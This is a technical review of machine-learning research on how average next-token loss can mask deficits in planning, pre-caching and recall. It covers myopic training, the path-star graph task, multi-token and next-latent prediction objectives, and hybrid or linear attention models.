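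$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The last argument stands for the weights at the current position, and the others for the weights that processed the past. The condition means that if the weights that processed the past stayed the same, no other weights at the current position would predict the current token better, on average over positions. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best model of any kind. Experiments estimate it by training one model to be myopic and another without that restriction.

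The gap in average loss between the myopic and ordinary models is the net result of two effects. Myopic training lowers the loss because each position can devote all its capacity to the current token, and raises it because later positions get less useful information from earlier ones. If the decrease is 0.30 nats per token and the increase is 0.32, the gap is 0.02 nats, the same as with a decrease of 0.01 and an increase of 0.03. But in the first case, the ordinary model was putting a lot of capacity into preparation, and the myopic model has lost the benefit.

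Measuring the bonus exactly would take a separate training run for every position. Wu and colleagues approximated it by training a second model to predict only the current token, while a frozen ordinary model supplied the hidden states for earlier positions. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the second model did only slightly better than the ordinary one, so the ordinary model was apparently giving up little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

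Another estimate comes from *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026). They gave the transformer two positions for each token, one to store information for later and one to make the prediction. Loss fell by 0.042 nats in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Some of that gain came from the extra computation. Control models that had the extra position but still combined both jobs achieved part of the gain, and that part grew with model size. Compared with these controls, separating the jobs lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats at each of the five model sizes tested.

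Competition between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones therefore seems to raise an ordinary model's loss by a few hundredths of a nat at most, and the effect shows no sign of growing over this range. Most of these results come from single runs, though Monea and colleagues confirmed the advantage at one size with three seeds. Both estimates are averages over all tokens, so the effect could still be severe on a rare subset of them.

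### A rare skill on an artificial task

Wu and colleagues designed a task that a small model could hardly do well without pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It must output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The model must copy the current number when the switch is off and add up the sines of the ten previous numbers when it is on. An efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it, even though the sine is never needed at that position. Without stored sines, a two-layer model has to compute all ten at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder.

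Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences of 64 positions for each of four values of $p$. They used the Huber loss, which squares small errors in predicted numbers and counts large ones roughly in proportion to their size. This is a regression loss, so nats and perplexity do not apply. They report the loss divided by $p$, which shows roughly how badly the model does when the switch is on. Multiplying that figure by $p$ gives the average loss a developer would see.

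| How often the switch is on | Loss divided by $p$: ordinary | Loss divided by $p$: myopic | Average loss: ordinary | Average loss: myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.097 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that copies perfectly but answers zero whenever the switch is on would score 1.26 in the columns divided by $p$. When the switch is on 1 per cent of the time, the myopic model scores 1.10, so it has barely learned to add the sines, while the ordinary model has removed more than 90 per cent of the error. Yet their average losses differ by only 0.01, at 0.011 for the myopic model and 0.001 for the ordinary one.

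The apparent size of that difference depends on what else the average includes. A model that always answered zero would have an average loss of about 0.43 at this setting. Relative to that baseline, the myopic model eliminates about 97 per cent of the loss and the ordinary model more than 99 per cent. A developer who saw only these percentages might think the models nearly equal, even though the myopic model lacks the harder skill.

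The ordinary model learned to prepare even at the 1 per cent setting, where there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine. It did so less accurately than when the skill was needed more often. Ordinary training can thus teach a skill that is needed so rarely that it has little effect on the average loss.

More training would probably not have helped the myopic model. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), an online summary of the research, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the myopic model's loss on this task stayed at its starting level throughout training. The ordinary model's loss was close to zero for most of training.

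The experiment shows that a training constraint can remove a skill while raising average loss only slightly. It cannot show how often real text requires such skills, because the designers chose how often the skill was needed and picked a calculation that a myopic model of this size could not do.

### Multiplication and spare positions

Multiplication is a more familiar skill that benefits from intermediate work. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture on 10 million problems with factors of up to eight digits. They wrote each number with its last digit first and added zeros to equalize lengths, so 73 became 3 7 0 0 in a four-digit format. They tested each model on 1,024 new problems for every pair of factor lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

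| Digits in the first and second factors | Ordinary | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 and 5 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 and 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 7 and 4 | 96% | 60% |
| 8 and 8 | 0% | 0% |

The models differ only at intermediate difficulty. Both can multiply a three-digit number by an eight-digit one, but neither can multiply two eight-digit numbers. A test with only very easy and very hard problems would have shown no difference between them.

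Scoring whole answers also makes the difference look larger than scoring each digit would, although the damage still matters to anyone who needs the correct product. If errors were independent, a model that got 89 per cent of digits right would get a whole twelve-digit answer right about a quarter of the time, which is close to the myopic model's result for multiplying four-digit by eight-digit numbers.

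Another experiment tested whether models use spare positions to compute things they need for later tokens. Wu and colleagues used factors of at most five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros contain no information and are trivial to predict, so an ordinary model can use those positions to work on the product. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved and got 99 per cent of the five-digit by five-digit problems right, while the myopic model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 39 to 5 per cent. The myopic model's training did not reward it for doing useful work while predicting zeros, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input also made it harder to attend to the right digits.

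Myopic training is attractive for safety because it leaves a model unable to do hidden calculations, but here that inability made the model much worse at a legitimate task.

### How large the penalty is on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of ordinary text from a reading-comprehension dataset. They also trained a version with no access to earlier positions, which had to predict each next token from the current token alone.

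| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats. Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model keeps about 94 per cent of that reduction. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what a model this small gains from its earlier computations. Their measurements of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters are consistent with this, since the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the off-diagonal part throughout training.

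But a developer would consider 0.12 nats a large penalty. It raises perplexity from 26.6 to 30.0, and it is over 40 times the variation between random seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured in a smaller model. The scaling laws in the earlier sections suggest that an ordinary model could match the myopic one with about a third to a half less compute, although those laws come from other data and the conversion is rough. So although the GPT-2 result is good evidence for breadcrumbs, it is not an example of a constraint that barely raises average loss.

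The penalty also varies with position in the sequence. On a 100,000-token sample from a collection of books, the ordinary model had a loss of 4.67 nats and the myopic model 4.77. The myopic model did better near the start of each sequence, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and worse later. The average penalty of 0.10 nats therefore includes some early positions where myopia helps.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap. They trained four-layer models on simple children's stories with ten random seeds. The average loss was 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a difference of 0.76 nats, which more than doubles the perplexity.

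Their method may account for some of this. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking gradients after the model computes the keys and values, whereas Wu and colleagues block them before. When gradients are blocked after this step, errors at one position cannot train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values, so it is also harder for the model to learn to read its context. The models and data differed too, so the two gaps do not establish a trend.

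The damage in the story models was uneven. A simple classifier could recover parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well from the myopic models' hidden states as from those of the ordinary models. In the ordinary models, pre-caching contributed most to a feature that tracked a token's position in the story. Basic grammar can therefore survive a constraint that greatly worsens average loss, and the constraint seems to harm something that depends more on the wider text.

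Code may be another place to look for the harm from this kind of training. Rofin and colleagues switched off individual features in Gemma 2, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were more likely than others to have an extreme ratio between the two effects, in either direction. But the features with the most delayed effects contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than those with more immediate effects. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The result does not settle what happens in longer plans, which may depend on features with no visible effect for many tokens.

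### Larger models and longer plans

The gap seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues trained eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same 10 million short sequences with ordinary or myopic training. The difference in loss increased with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching becomes significant in the larger models. Hanna and Ameisen looked inside models and found that latent planning also increases with scale.

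The Pythia result needs careful interpretation because Wu and colleagues started from ordinarily trained checkpoints, as the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. Those models may have kept some of their pre-caching, in which case the measured gap is too small. They may also have still been adjusting to the new rule when training stopped, and models trained myopically from the start might have done better.

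Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, trained ordinary and myopic transformers at four sizes from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the training settings separately for each design. They reported that myopic training carried a minimal loss penalty at the smallest size and a growing one at larger sizes. They described the experiments as preliminary and warned against treating them as strong evidence. The result agrees with the Pythia trend, but they published no figures, so it doesn't show how fast the penalty grows.

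The larger Pythia models also lost more on standard benchmarks. Wu and colleagues used LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, and two sets of science questions. None of these requires a model to carry out a many-step plan. The myopic models also had a higher loss, and models that are worse in general would be expected to score lower. To find out whether myopia harms some abilities more than others, researchers would have to compare each myopic model with an ordinary model of the same loss.

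The GPT-2 and Pythia runs both used sequences of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. That is long enough for a model to prepare for the end of a sentence, but not for a story ending that depends on events several chapters earlier. GPT-2's myopia gap widened over the course of a sequence, so it might be larger in long documents. But longer texts also leave more breadcrumbs for a myopic model to use, and finding out which effect is stronger would require training on long sequences.

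## Controlled planning tasks where next-token scores look good and planning fails

Ordinary training rewards a model for preparing for later tokens, but it can still fail to teach a simple plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a path-finding task on which models predict nearly every token of the answer correctly but solve no more problems than they would by guessing. Models show similar gaps between next-token scores and planning on taxi routes and arithmetic puzzles, and training them to predict further ahead narrows some of these gaps. All these tasks are artificial, and the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the tasks.

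### The path-star task

The roundabout in the earlier sections is a version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's task, which later researchers call path-star. The graph has a central start node with several arms leading out of it, each an unbranched chain of nodes. With five arms, each five nodes long counting the start node, the graph has 21 nodes and 20 edges. Each problem has new random numbers below 100 as node labels, so the model cannot memorise a map.

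A training sequence has three parts:

1. The list of edges in random order, each written as a pair of nodes with the one nearer the start first.
2. The start node and the goal, which is the last node of one arm.
3. The path from the start to the goal.

The loss applies only to the path, because nobody could predict the random numbers in the first two parts.

Suppose the start is 40, the goal is 62 and the correct path is 40, 7, 81, 23, 62. The edge list contains five pairs that begin with 40, and only one of them leads to 62. To choose 7, the model has to work backward from the goal. It finds the pair that ends in 62, which gives 23, then the pair that ends in 23, which gives 81, and then the pair that ends in 81, which gives 7. Each lookup depends on the one before. The next node, 81, is much easier to predict because only one pair begins with 7.

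Under teacher forcing, the input always contains the true previous node, so a model using the Clever Hans shortcut predicts every node after the first step with one lookup. The model only has to copy the start node, so the token for the first step is the only hard one in the path.

As in the roundabout example, a model that has learned only the shortcut has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first token and zero on the other four, so its loss averages 0.32 nats over the path. It gets 84 per cent of the path's tokens right under teacher forcing, but solves only 20 per cent of the problems when it has to write the path itself.

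Even this loss would be too small to notice in the average over a large mixed corpus. Each problem takes about 70 tokens. If such problems made up 1 per cent of a trillion-token corpus, there would be about 140 million of them, and one token in 7,000 would be a hard first step. Guessing at every one of these steps would add 0.00023 nats to the average loss, less than a tenth of the variation between random seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured. The random edge lists would add far more, but they would add the same amount for a model that can plan.

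### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 problems: a small transformer with no earlier training, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent memory instead of attention. The table gives the percentage of new problems with five arms of length five that each model solved.

| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
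| Ordinary | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Path written from goal to start | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Teacherless | 0 | 99.0 | 0 |

To check that the models were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first step and let them continue. In at least 99.5 per cent of cases, the models followed the arm containing that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Writing the path backwards makes every step a single lookup, because only one edge leads into each node. All three models solved nearly every problem this way, so they could handle the individual lookups. A model that writes out its reasoning could make the problem easy by listing the path backwards before answering. Path-star therefore tests latent planning, where the model has to trace the path internally before it writes the first step.

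Teacherless training replaces the true path in the model's input with identical placeholder tokens and trains the model to predict the whole path at once. The model has no previous node to look up, so it cannot use the shortcut. GPT-2 Large learned to plan under this training, but the other two models could not fit the training problems.

Training the model on the hard token alone did not fix the failure. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, it still got just 18.9 per cent right. They argue that finding the first step requires a chain of operations, and the answer is right only if every operation is right, so partial progress does not reduce the loss. If the chain had four operations with ten candidates for each, the model would have to search 10,000 combinations. Learning to predict the later nodes could teach the model shorter parts of the chain,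 but the shortcut already predicts those nodes.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. They point out that path-star may not meet those assumptions, because all its steps use the same operation. A model biased toward repeating one operation would have only ten candidates to try, so the proof does not establish that path-star is intractable.

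The figure of 1.61 nats also depends on the model spreading its probability evenly when it guesses. Models trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems can memorise the first steps instead, and may then be confidently wrong on new problems, which gives a higher loss. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure with 2 million problems and found overfitting in every run with the original format. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found that failed models do settle on equal probabilities when they train on an endless supply of new problems. The calculation for a mixed corpus fits this second case better.

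### Changes that make the task learnable

Path-star results are fragile, which is the main objection to drawing broad conclusions from them. In the 2024 experiments, Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and in order and shuffled only the arms. With two arms, all 11 training runs succeeded, but with five arms only one did. When the start and goal also came before the graph, every run succeeded with up to five arms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in ordered arms the correct first step is always a fixed distance before the goal, so a model can find it by counting back without tracing the path. When the edges were fully shuffled, moving the start and goal to the front did not help.

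Frydenlund's 2025 experiments provide stronger evidence. Small transformers trained in the ordinary way on 100 million new problems each still failed, even on a graph of nine nodes. But hiding some of the true path nodes in the input, or replacing them with random ones, made the task learnable. Both are common ways to add noise to training data, and the model still predicted one token at a time from left to right.

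This could work because hiding the earlier steps gives the model easy versions of the hard problem to train on. In the example, if the model cannot see 7 when it has to predict 81, it must trace back from 62 to 23 and then to 81. This is the procedure for finding the first step, but one lookup shorter. Predicting 23 with the earlier steps hidden takes only one lookup. The model can therefore learn the procedure one step at a time.

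Frydenlund concludes that the claim against next-token prediction is unfounded or at least extremely limited. The experiments refute the claim that a standard model trained on next tokens cannot learn the path-star task, although success became less frequent as the graphs grew. They also make it harder to extrapolate from this task to ordinary text, which may contain many easier versions of the same planning problem. But they don't make the failure easier to notice, because a developer who looked only at average loss would have no reason to try hiding tokens.

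*Looking beyond the next token* also changes the data, not the architecture. In half of the training examples, its method, Trelawney, inserts a later part of the sequence at an earlier point, between two special markers. In the example, 81 and 23 might appear between the markers before the model has to predict 7. No preceding node reveals the inserted nodes, so training encourages the model to trace back from the goal.

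On graphs with five arms of length five, Trelawney raised the accuracy of a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 20 to 100 per cent. The model did not have to write the inserted nodes at test time. On graphs with two arms of length ten, it still did no better than chance when it wrote the path directly, but it solved 91 per cent of the problems when it first wrote a subgoal of its own. Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, stayed close to that of the ordinary model.

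The same experiments show that the original failure depends on the model. After ordinary next-token training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved every test problem with two or five arms of length five. It still guessed when there were 20 arms, or two arms of length ten. Bachmann and Nagarajan had not tested very large models, and they warned that some pretrained models might already be able to find paths.

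They had also conjectured that teacher forcing produces aimless stories. The Trelawney results give this little support. When GPT-4 compared short stories by a Trelawney model and an ordinary one, it preferred the Trelawney story only 40 per cent of the time. Trelawney did better when a user supplied a sentence for the story to reach, but that tests whether a model can follow a given goal, not whether it can choose a good one.

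### Training models to look further ahead

Several methods change the training objective instead. Multi-token prediction adds output heads that predict tokens further ahead from the same position. The model usually drops these heads when it generates text, and writes one token at a time as before. Multi-token prediction is roughly the opposite of myopic training, because it directly trains each position to predict later tokens as well as the next one.

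*Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) introduced a joint version of multi-token prediction. In the standard version, each head predicts its own token without knowing the tokens in between. The joint version reveals those tokens to a small extra module, which must combine them with what the model stored at the current position.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a transformer with a small auxiliary network that predicts the transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. Training penalises both networks when the prediction is wrong. This encourages the transformer to keep, at each position, a compact summary of everything in the past that matters for the future.

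The results of these methods on path-star also depend on the set-up. Ahn and colleagues generated new problems for every batch and used 50 node labels. Standard multi-token prediction solved only their smallest graph, which had two arms of length five, while the joint version also solved a graph with five arms of length five and another with two arms of length ten. Teoh and colleagues went back to 200,000 fixed problems and 100 labels, and only next-latent prediction solved all three of their graphs. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a masked-prediction objective, in which the model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in the sequence, also solves the task reliably.

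### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Teoh and colleagues also used random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. They trained four models on 91 million routes, and each model's most likely next turn was legal at that point on the street map in 100 per cent of tests.

They then gave the models pairs of pickup and drop-off points that had not appeared in training. In one test, the models chose every turn themselves. In another, the experimenters replaced the models' choices with a random legal turn 75 per cent of the time, and the models had to recover from these detours.

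| Training | Legal next turn | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 97.0% | 85.0% |
| Multi-token | 100% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Joint multi-token | 100% | 97.1% | 87.0% |
| Next-latent | 100% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

With detours, the ordinary model failed three times as often as the multi-token and next-latent models. Testing whole routes without detours would not have revealed much of this difference, because all four models were within two percentage points of each other on that test.

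The legal-turn test is coarser than cross-entropy loss because it checks only the model's top choice. Two models can both score 100 per cent while assigning quite different probabilities to the turns. The experiment therefore shows that models with a perfect next-token score can still differ in an important way, but it does not compare models with matched loss.

It's also unclear why multi-token prediction helped. A model that has learned the street map should continue the same way after two different routes to the same intersection, provided the destination is the same. The ordinary model did this 65 per cent of the time, the multi-token model 64 per cent and the next-latent model 71 per cent.

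### Countdown and logic puzzles

Countdown gives a model several numbers and asks it to reach a target with basic arithmetic. For example, given 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, the model can write 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Multiplying 90 by 8 looks unpromising unless the model has already planned the final division.

Teoh and colleagues trained models on 500,000 problems and tested them on targets that were not in the training data. They placed eight pause tokens, which carry no information, after the target to give the models extra computation before the first equation. Averaged over three random seeds, models solved 33.1 per cent of the problems with ordinary training, 57.3 per cent with multi-token prediction eight steps ahead, and 58.7 per cent with next-latent prediction eight steps ahead. When trained to predict one step ahead, models solved 39.2 per cent with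 multi-token prediction and 54.8 per cent with next-latent prediction.

The errors suggest a failure of planning more than of arithmetic. In the ordinary model and the models trained to look one step ahead, most false equations came at the end. A model would write correct equations until it could no longer reach the target, then write a false one that gave the target number.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference on Countdown, where the ordinary model solved 60.3 per cent of the problems and the best multi-token model solved 64.9 per cent. The size of the benefit evidently depends on details of the data and training, so the 24-point gap in the other experiment is not a general estimate of how much next-token training hurts planning.

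In another puzzle, the model had to set a list of variables to true or false so that a logical formula held. It solved 10.4 per cent of these problems after ordinary training and 87.5 per cent after training to predict seven tokens. A wrong value for an early variable can make the rest of the formula impossible to satisfy, so the model has to work out much of the solution before it writes anything.

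### Why multi-token prediction helps

Huang and colleagues explain the benefit with an analysis of the smallest interesting star graph, which has two arms and a single node between the start and each end. The input lists the edges, then the goal, then the start, and the model must produce the middle node. A transformer with two layers can do this by tracing the path backwards:

1. The first layer copies information from the position just before. At the end of the input, this brings in the goal. In the edge list, it brings the middle node to the place where the goal appears, because the middle node comes first in that edge.
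2. The second layer uses the goal to find that place in the edge list, and reads off the middle node that the first layer has copied there.

The two training objectives differ in how easily the first layer learns to look one position back. With multi-token prediction, an extra head must predict the goal, which comes two tokens later in the output. In the simplified model, this head reads directly from the first layer. The goal is always one position back, so the extra loss trains the first layer to look there. The second layer then only has to learn to match the goal with its other occurrence.

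With next-token prediction, the first layer receives its training signal through the second. When training begins, the second layer attends to all positions equally, so the first layer is rewarded for attending to any position that might hold the middle node. The middle node is somewhere in the edge list but never in the position just before the end, which holds the goal. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent therefore reduces attention to the one position that the backward solution depends on.

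The model could represent the solution under either objective, but only multi-token training leads towards it. The proofs cover a two-layer model with some weights fixed and assume that the layers learn one after the other. But Huang and colleagues found the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms of length five.

They also tested whether multi-token prediction helps only because it blocks the shortcut. In a binary tree, every node before the end branches in two, so the previous node never determines the next one. Ordinary training improved on these trees with more data and larger models, whereas it had stayed at 50 per cent on a star graph with two arms. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. The shortcut therefore accounts for part of the failure on path-star, and the poor training signal for early layers may account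 for more of it.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*. They studied fixed graphs, where a model may see paths from A to B and from B to C in training but none from A to C. Next-token training teaches the model which goals the training paths reach from each node. According to their analysis, a loss on the token after next can teach it connections that no training path shows, along with some false edges.

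In their results, standard two-token prediction raised accuracy on the two hardest groups of paths, from 64.3 to 66.8 per cent and from 33.3 to 35.6 per cent, but lowered it slightly on the two easier groups. Most test paths were easy, so overall accuracy fell from 89.3 to 88.7 per cent. A developer who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the change made planning worse.

Predicting more tokens does not guarantee better planning. On Blocksworld, a classic problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, standard two-token prediction solved 42.4 per cent of the problems with the smallest training set, while ordinary training solved 45.6 per cent. A different design, which uses an additional transformer layer for the later token, solved 51.3 per cent.

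### Higher loss with unchanged benchmarks at 1.3 billion parameters

These methods can improve planning, but they tend to raise average loss on ordinary text, so a developer cannot rely on the loss to find them. Ahn and colleagues trained language models with 162 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. The joint method raised next-token loss from 3.062 nats to between 3.100 and 3.119, depending on how far ahead the model had to predict.

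Teoh and colleagues trained larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The number in brackets is how many extra tokens or hidden states each model learned to predict.

| Training | Perplexity | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.52 | 58.82% |
| Multi-token (1) | 10.90 | 58.73% |
| Multi-token (2) | 11.00 | 58.69% |
| Next-latent (1) | 10.83 | 58.79% |
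| Next-latent (2) | 10.88 | 59.21% |

The rise from 10.52 to 10.90 is an average loss penalty of about 0.035 nats. This is unlikely to be noise, because it is 13 times the variation between seeds in the smaller models of Ajroldi and colleagues. Yet average accuracy barely moved. People who rely on average loss worry about the reverse case, in which abilities decline while the loss barely changes. Benchmark scores are noisy, however, so a small decline in ability could have gone unnoticed here.

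The penalty also varied across texts. With two extra tokens, perplexity rose on the web text but fell from 20.26 to 18.34 on LAMBADA, the last-word test. This hints that looking ahead improves some predictions while worsening more common ones, but LAMBADA tests the use of earlier text and does not require planning.

Teoh and colleagues did not test planning in the 1.3-billion-parameter models. They measured only standard benchmark scores and text generation speed for those models. Their path-star, taxi and Countdown results come from separate models trained only on those tasks. A developer who ranked the five language models by perplexity would choose ordinary training, but could not tell from these measurements whether that choice would lose any planning ability.

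## Cheaper attention: equal headline scores, unequal multi-step performance

Companies that replace full attention to save computation are testing a constraint on much larger models than the planning experiments used. Some of these models match full attention on standard benchmarks, and some have lower average loss, yet several retrieve details from long texts less reliably. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, also found that its early hybrid models were worse at multi-hop reasoning, or combining several pieces of information in sequence. But most of the measured decline is in retrieval, and there is little direct evidence about planning.

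### What each kind of attention lets a model look up

With full attention, a model can read directly from any earlier token, but it has to store a key and a value for each one.

A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, such as the last 4,096. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because tokens inside the window may carry information from earlier tokens. But each intermediate position has to pass a detail on before it is clear whether a later token will need it, which is a form of pre-caching.

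Linear attention, as in Gated DeltaNet, has a fixed-size memory that can hold information from anywhere in the text, but the model has to select what to keep before it processes the question. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that for a text of 32,000 tokens, one Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 mebibyte, compared with 16 for a sliding-window layer and 128 for a full-attention layer.

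Sparse attention stores every token and uses a small selector to choose which ones to read. Hybrid models combine full-attention layers with layers that use less compute.

Long tasks depend on these lookups even when the model plans well. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) reports that models with only sliding-window attention soon stopped benefiting from longer reasoning. Once the reasoning outgrew the window, the model could no longer read the problem or its list of tools. A model that fails a long task may therefore have lost a detail rather than planned badly.

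Companies often compare cheaper attention with full attention on similar data. These comparisons are natural experiments on which abilities a model loses when its attention is constrained, although few of the companies set out to measure planning.

### Recall tokens in Zoology

The clearest early example of an average hiding a damaged skill is in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023). They trained 17 models on the Pile, a large collection of text, to compare attention with designs that need less compute. These designs were built mainly from gated convolutions, which mix tokens using filters that stay the same for every text. They suspected that the convolutional models had trouble with associative recall, such as looking back to an earlier "Tim Rice" to predict "Rice" after the next "Tim".

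To find such tokens automatically, they looked for pairs of consecutive tokens that had already appeared in the same text. A model can memorise common pairs such as "of the" during training, so they kept only pairs that appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. They labelled the second token of each remaining pair as a recall token. These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the test text.

The table gives the loss in nats for three models with about 360 million parameters. Hyena is a gated-convolution model. RWKV is usually described as a recurrent network, but Arora and colleagues show it can also be written as a convolution.

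| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

RWKV's average loss was only 0.03 nats higher than the attention model's, but its loss on recall tokens was 0.65 nats higher. The typical probability of the right recall token was about 50 per cent for the attention model and 26 per cent for RWKV. RWKV was slightly better on all other tokens, which offset part of this difference in the average. Without that offset, an average penalty of 0.03 nats would have meant a penalty of about 0.5 nats on recall tokens.

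A developer would notice a penalty of 0.03 nats, which is well above the usual variation between random seeds, but couldn't tell from the average that the whole penalty came from one skill. Making the model larger was also a poor remedy. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

Earlier synthetic tests did not reveal the problem because they required only one recall per text and used a small vocabulary, so gated-convolution models could solve them perfectly. When Arora and colleagues required several recalls at varying positions, two-layer versions of these models needed a width at least proportional to text length. Attention solved the task with a width of 64 at every length tested, up to 512 tokens.

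They then added three attention layers to a simple gated-convolution model of about 350 million parameters. Its loss on recall tokens fell from 1.79 to 0.67 nats, and its average loss fell from 2.40 to 2.15, below that of the attention model. Applying attention only at tokens already seen in the text gave a loss of 0.86 on recall tokens, compared with 1.82 when it was applied at random tokens. The original model therefore lacked lookup, which a few attention layers were enough to restore.

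### Hybrids with lower loss

Results from larger hybrids confirm that layers that use less compute need not raise average loss. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted scaling laws to models that combine linear and full attention and found that these hybrids consistently reached a lower training loss than full-attention models for the same compute. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the linear layers in such models help work out what to look for, and the full-attention layers look it up.

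Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces OLMo3's sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Its loss was 2.14 nats, compared with 2.17 for OLMo3, and it reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for OLMo3 with the same context-extension method. Three quarters of OLMo3's layers already attend only to nearby tokens, so these results do not show how either model would compare with one that uses full attention in every layer.

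Lower loss did not at first bring higher scores on every task. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored higher than OLMo3 on mathematics (27.0 versus 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 versus 19.6). After further training on selected data, the hybrid was ahead in both. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on the stage of training.

Recurrent layers can also add a multi-step ability that transformers lack. In one synthetic task, Merrill and colleagues gave small models a list of bits and five variables that pointed to positions in the list. The models had to track a series of swaps between the variables' values, then look up the bit that one variable pointed to. Both the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse as the task grew longer, while a hybrid of the two stayed almost perfect.

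That success depended on doubling one term in the recurrent layer's update rule, which lets the memory alternate between two states, as a swap requires. Without this change, the hybrid's accuracy with 128 swaps fell to 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two hybrids with the same mixture of layers can therefore differ greatly in what they learn. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet without the change, but the experiment does not show whether this harms its performance on real tasks.

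### Equal loss from opposite strengths

Li and Merrill (2026) updated the method of *Zoology* in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*. They compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on the same data. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had roughly equal average loss.

The averages were equal because two differences cancelled out. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than either attention model's. But it did better than the transformer on nouns, verbs and similar words that did not complete a repeated sequence. A developer who compared only the averages would have seen no penalty for removing attention.

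The hybrid had the lowest loss on those new words and lacked the recurrent model's weakness on repeated sequences. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models, the hybrid's advantage was 0.038 nats on content words, 0.024 on function words such as prepositions, and close to zero on long repeated sequences. In a separate test, the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrence helps a model track the changing state of a text, and attention helps it find exact text from earlier.

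These slices separate copying from other kinds of prediction, but they don't isolate planning. To predict a repeated five-token sequence, the model has to look back at earlier text. Predicting a new noun may or may not depend on what the model has worked out about later text.

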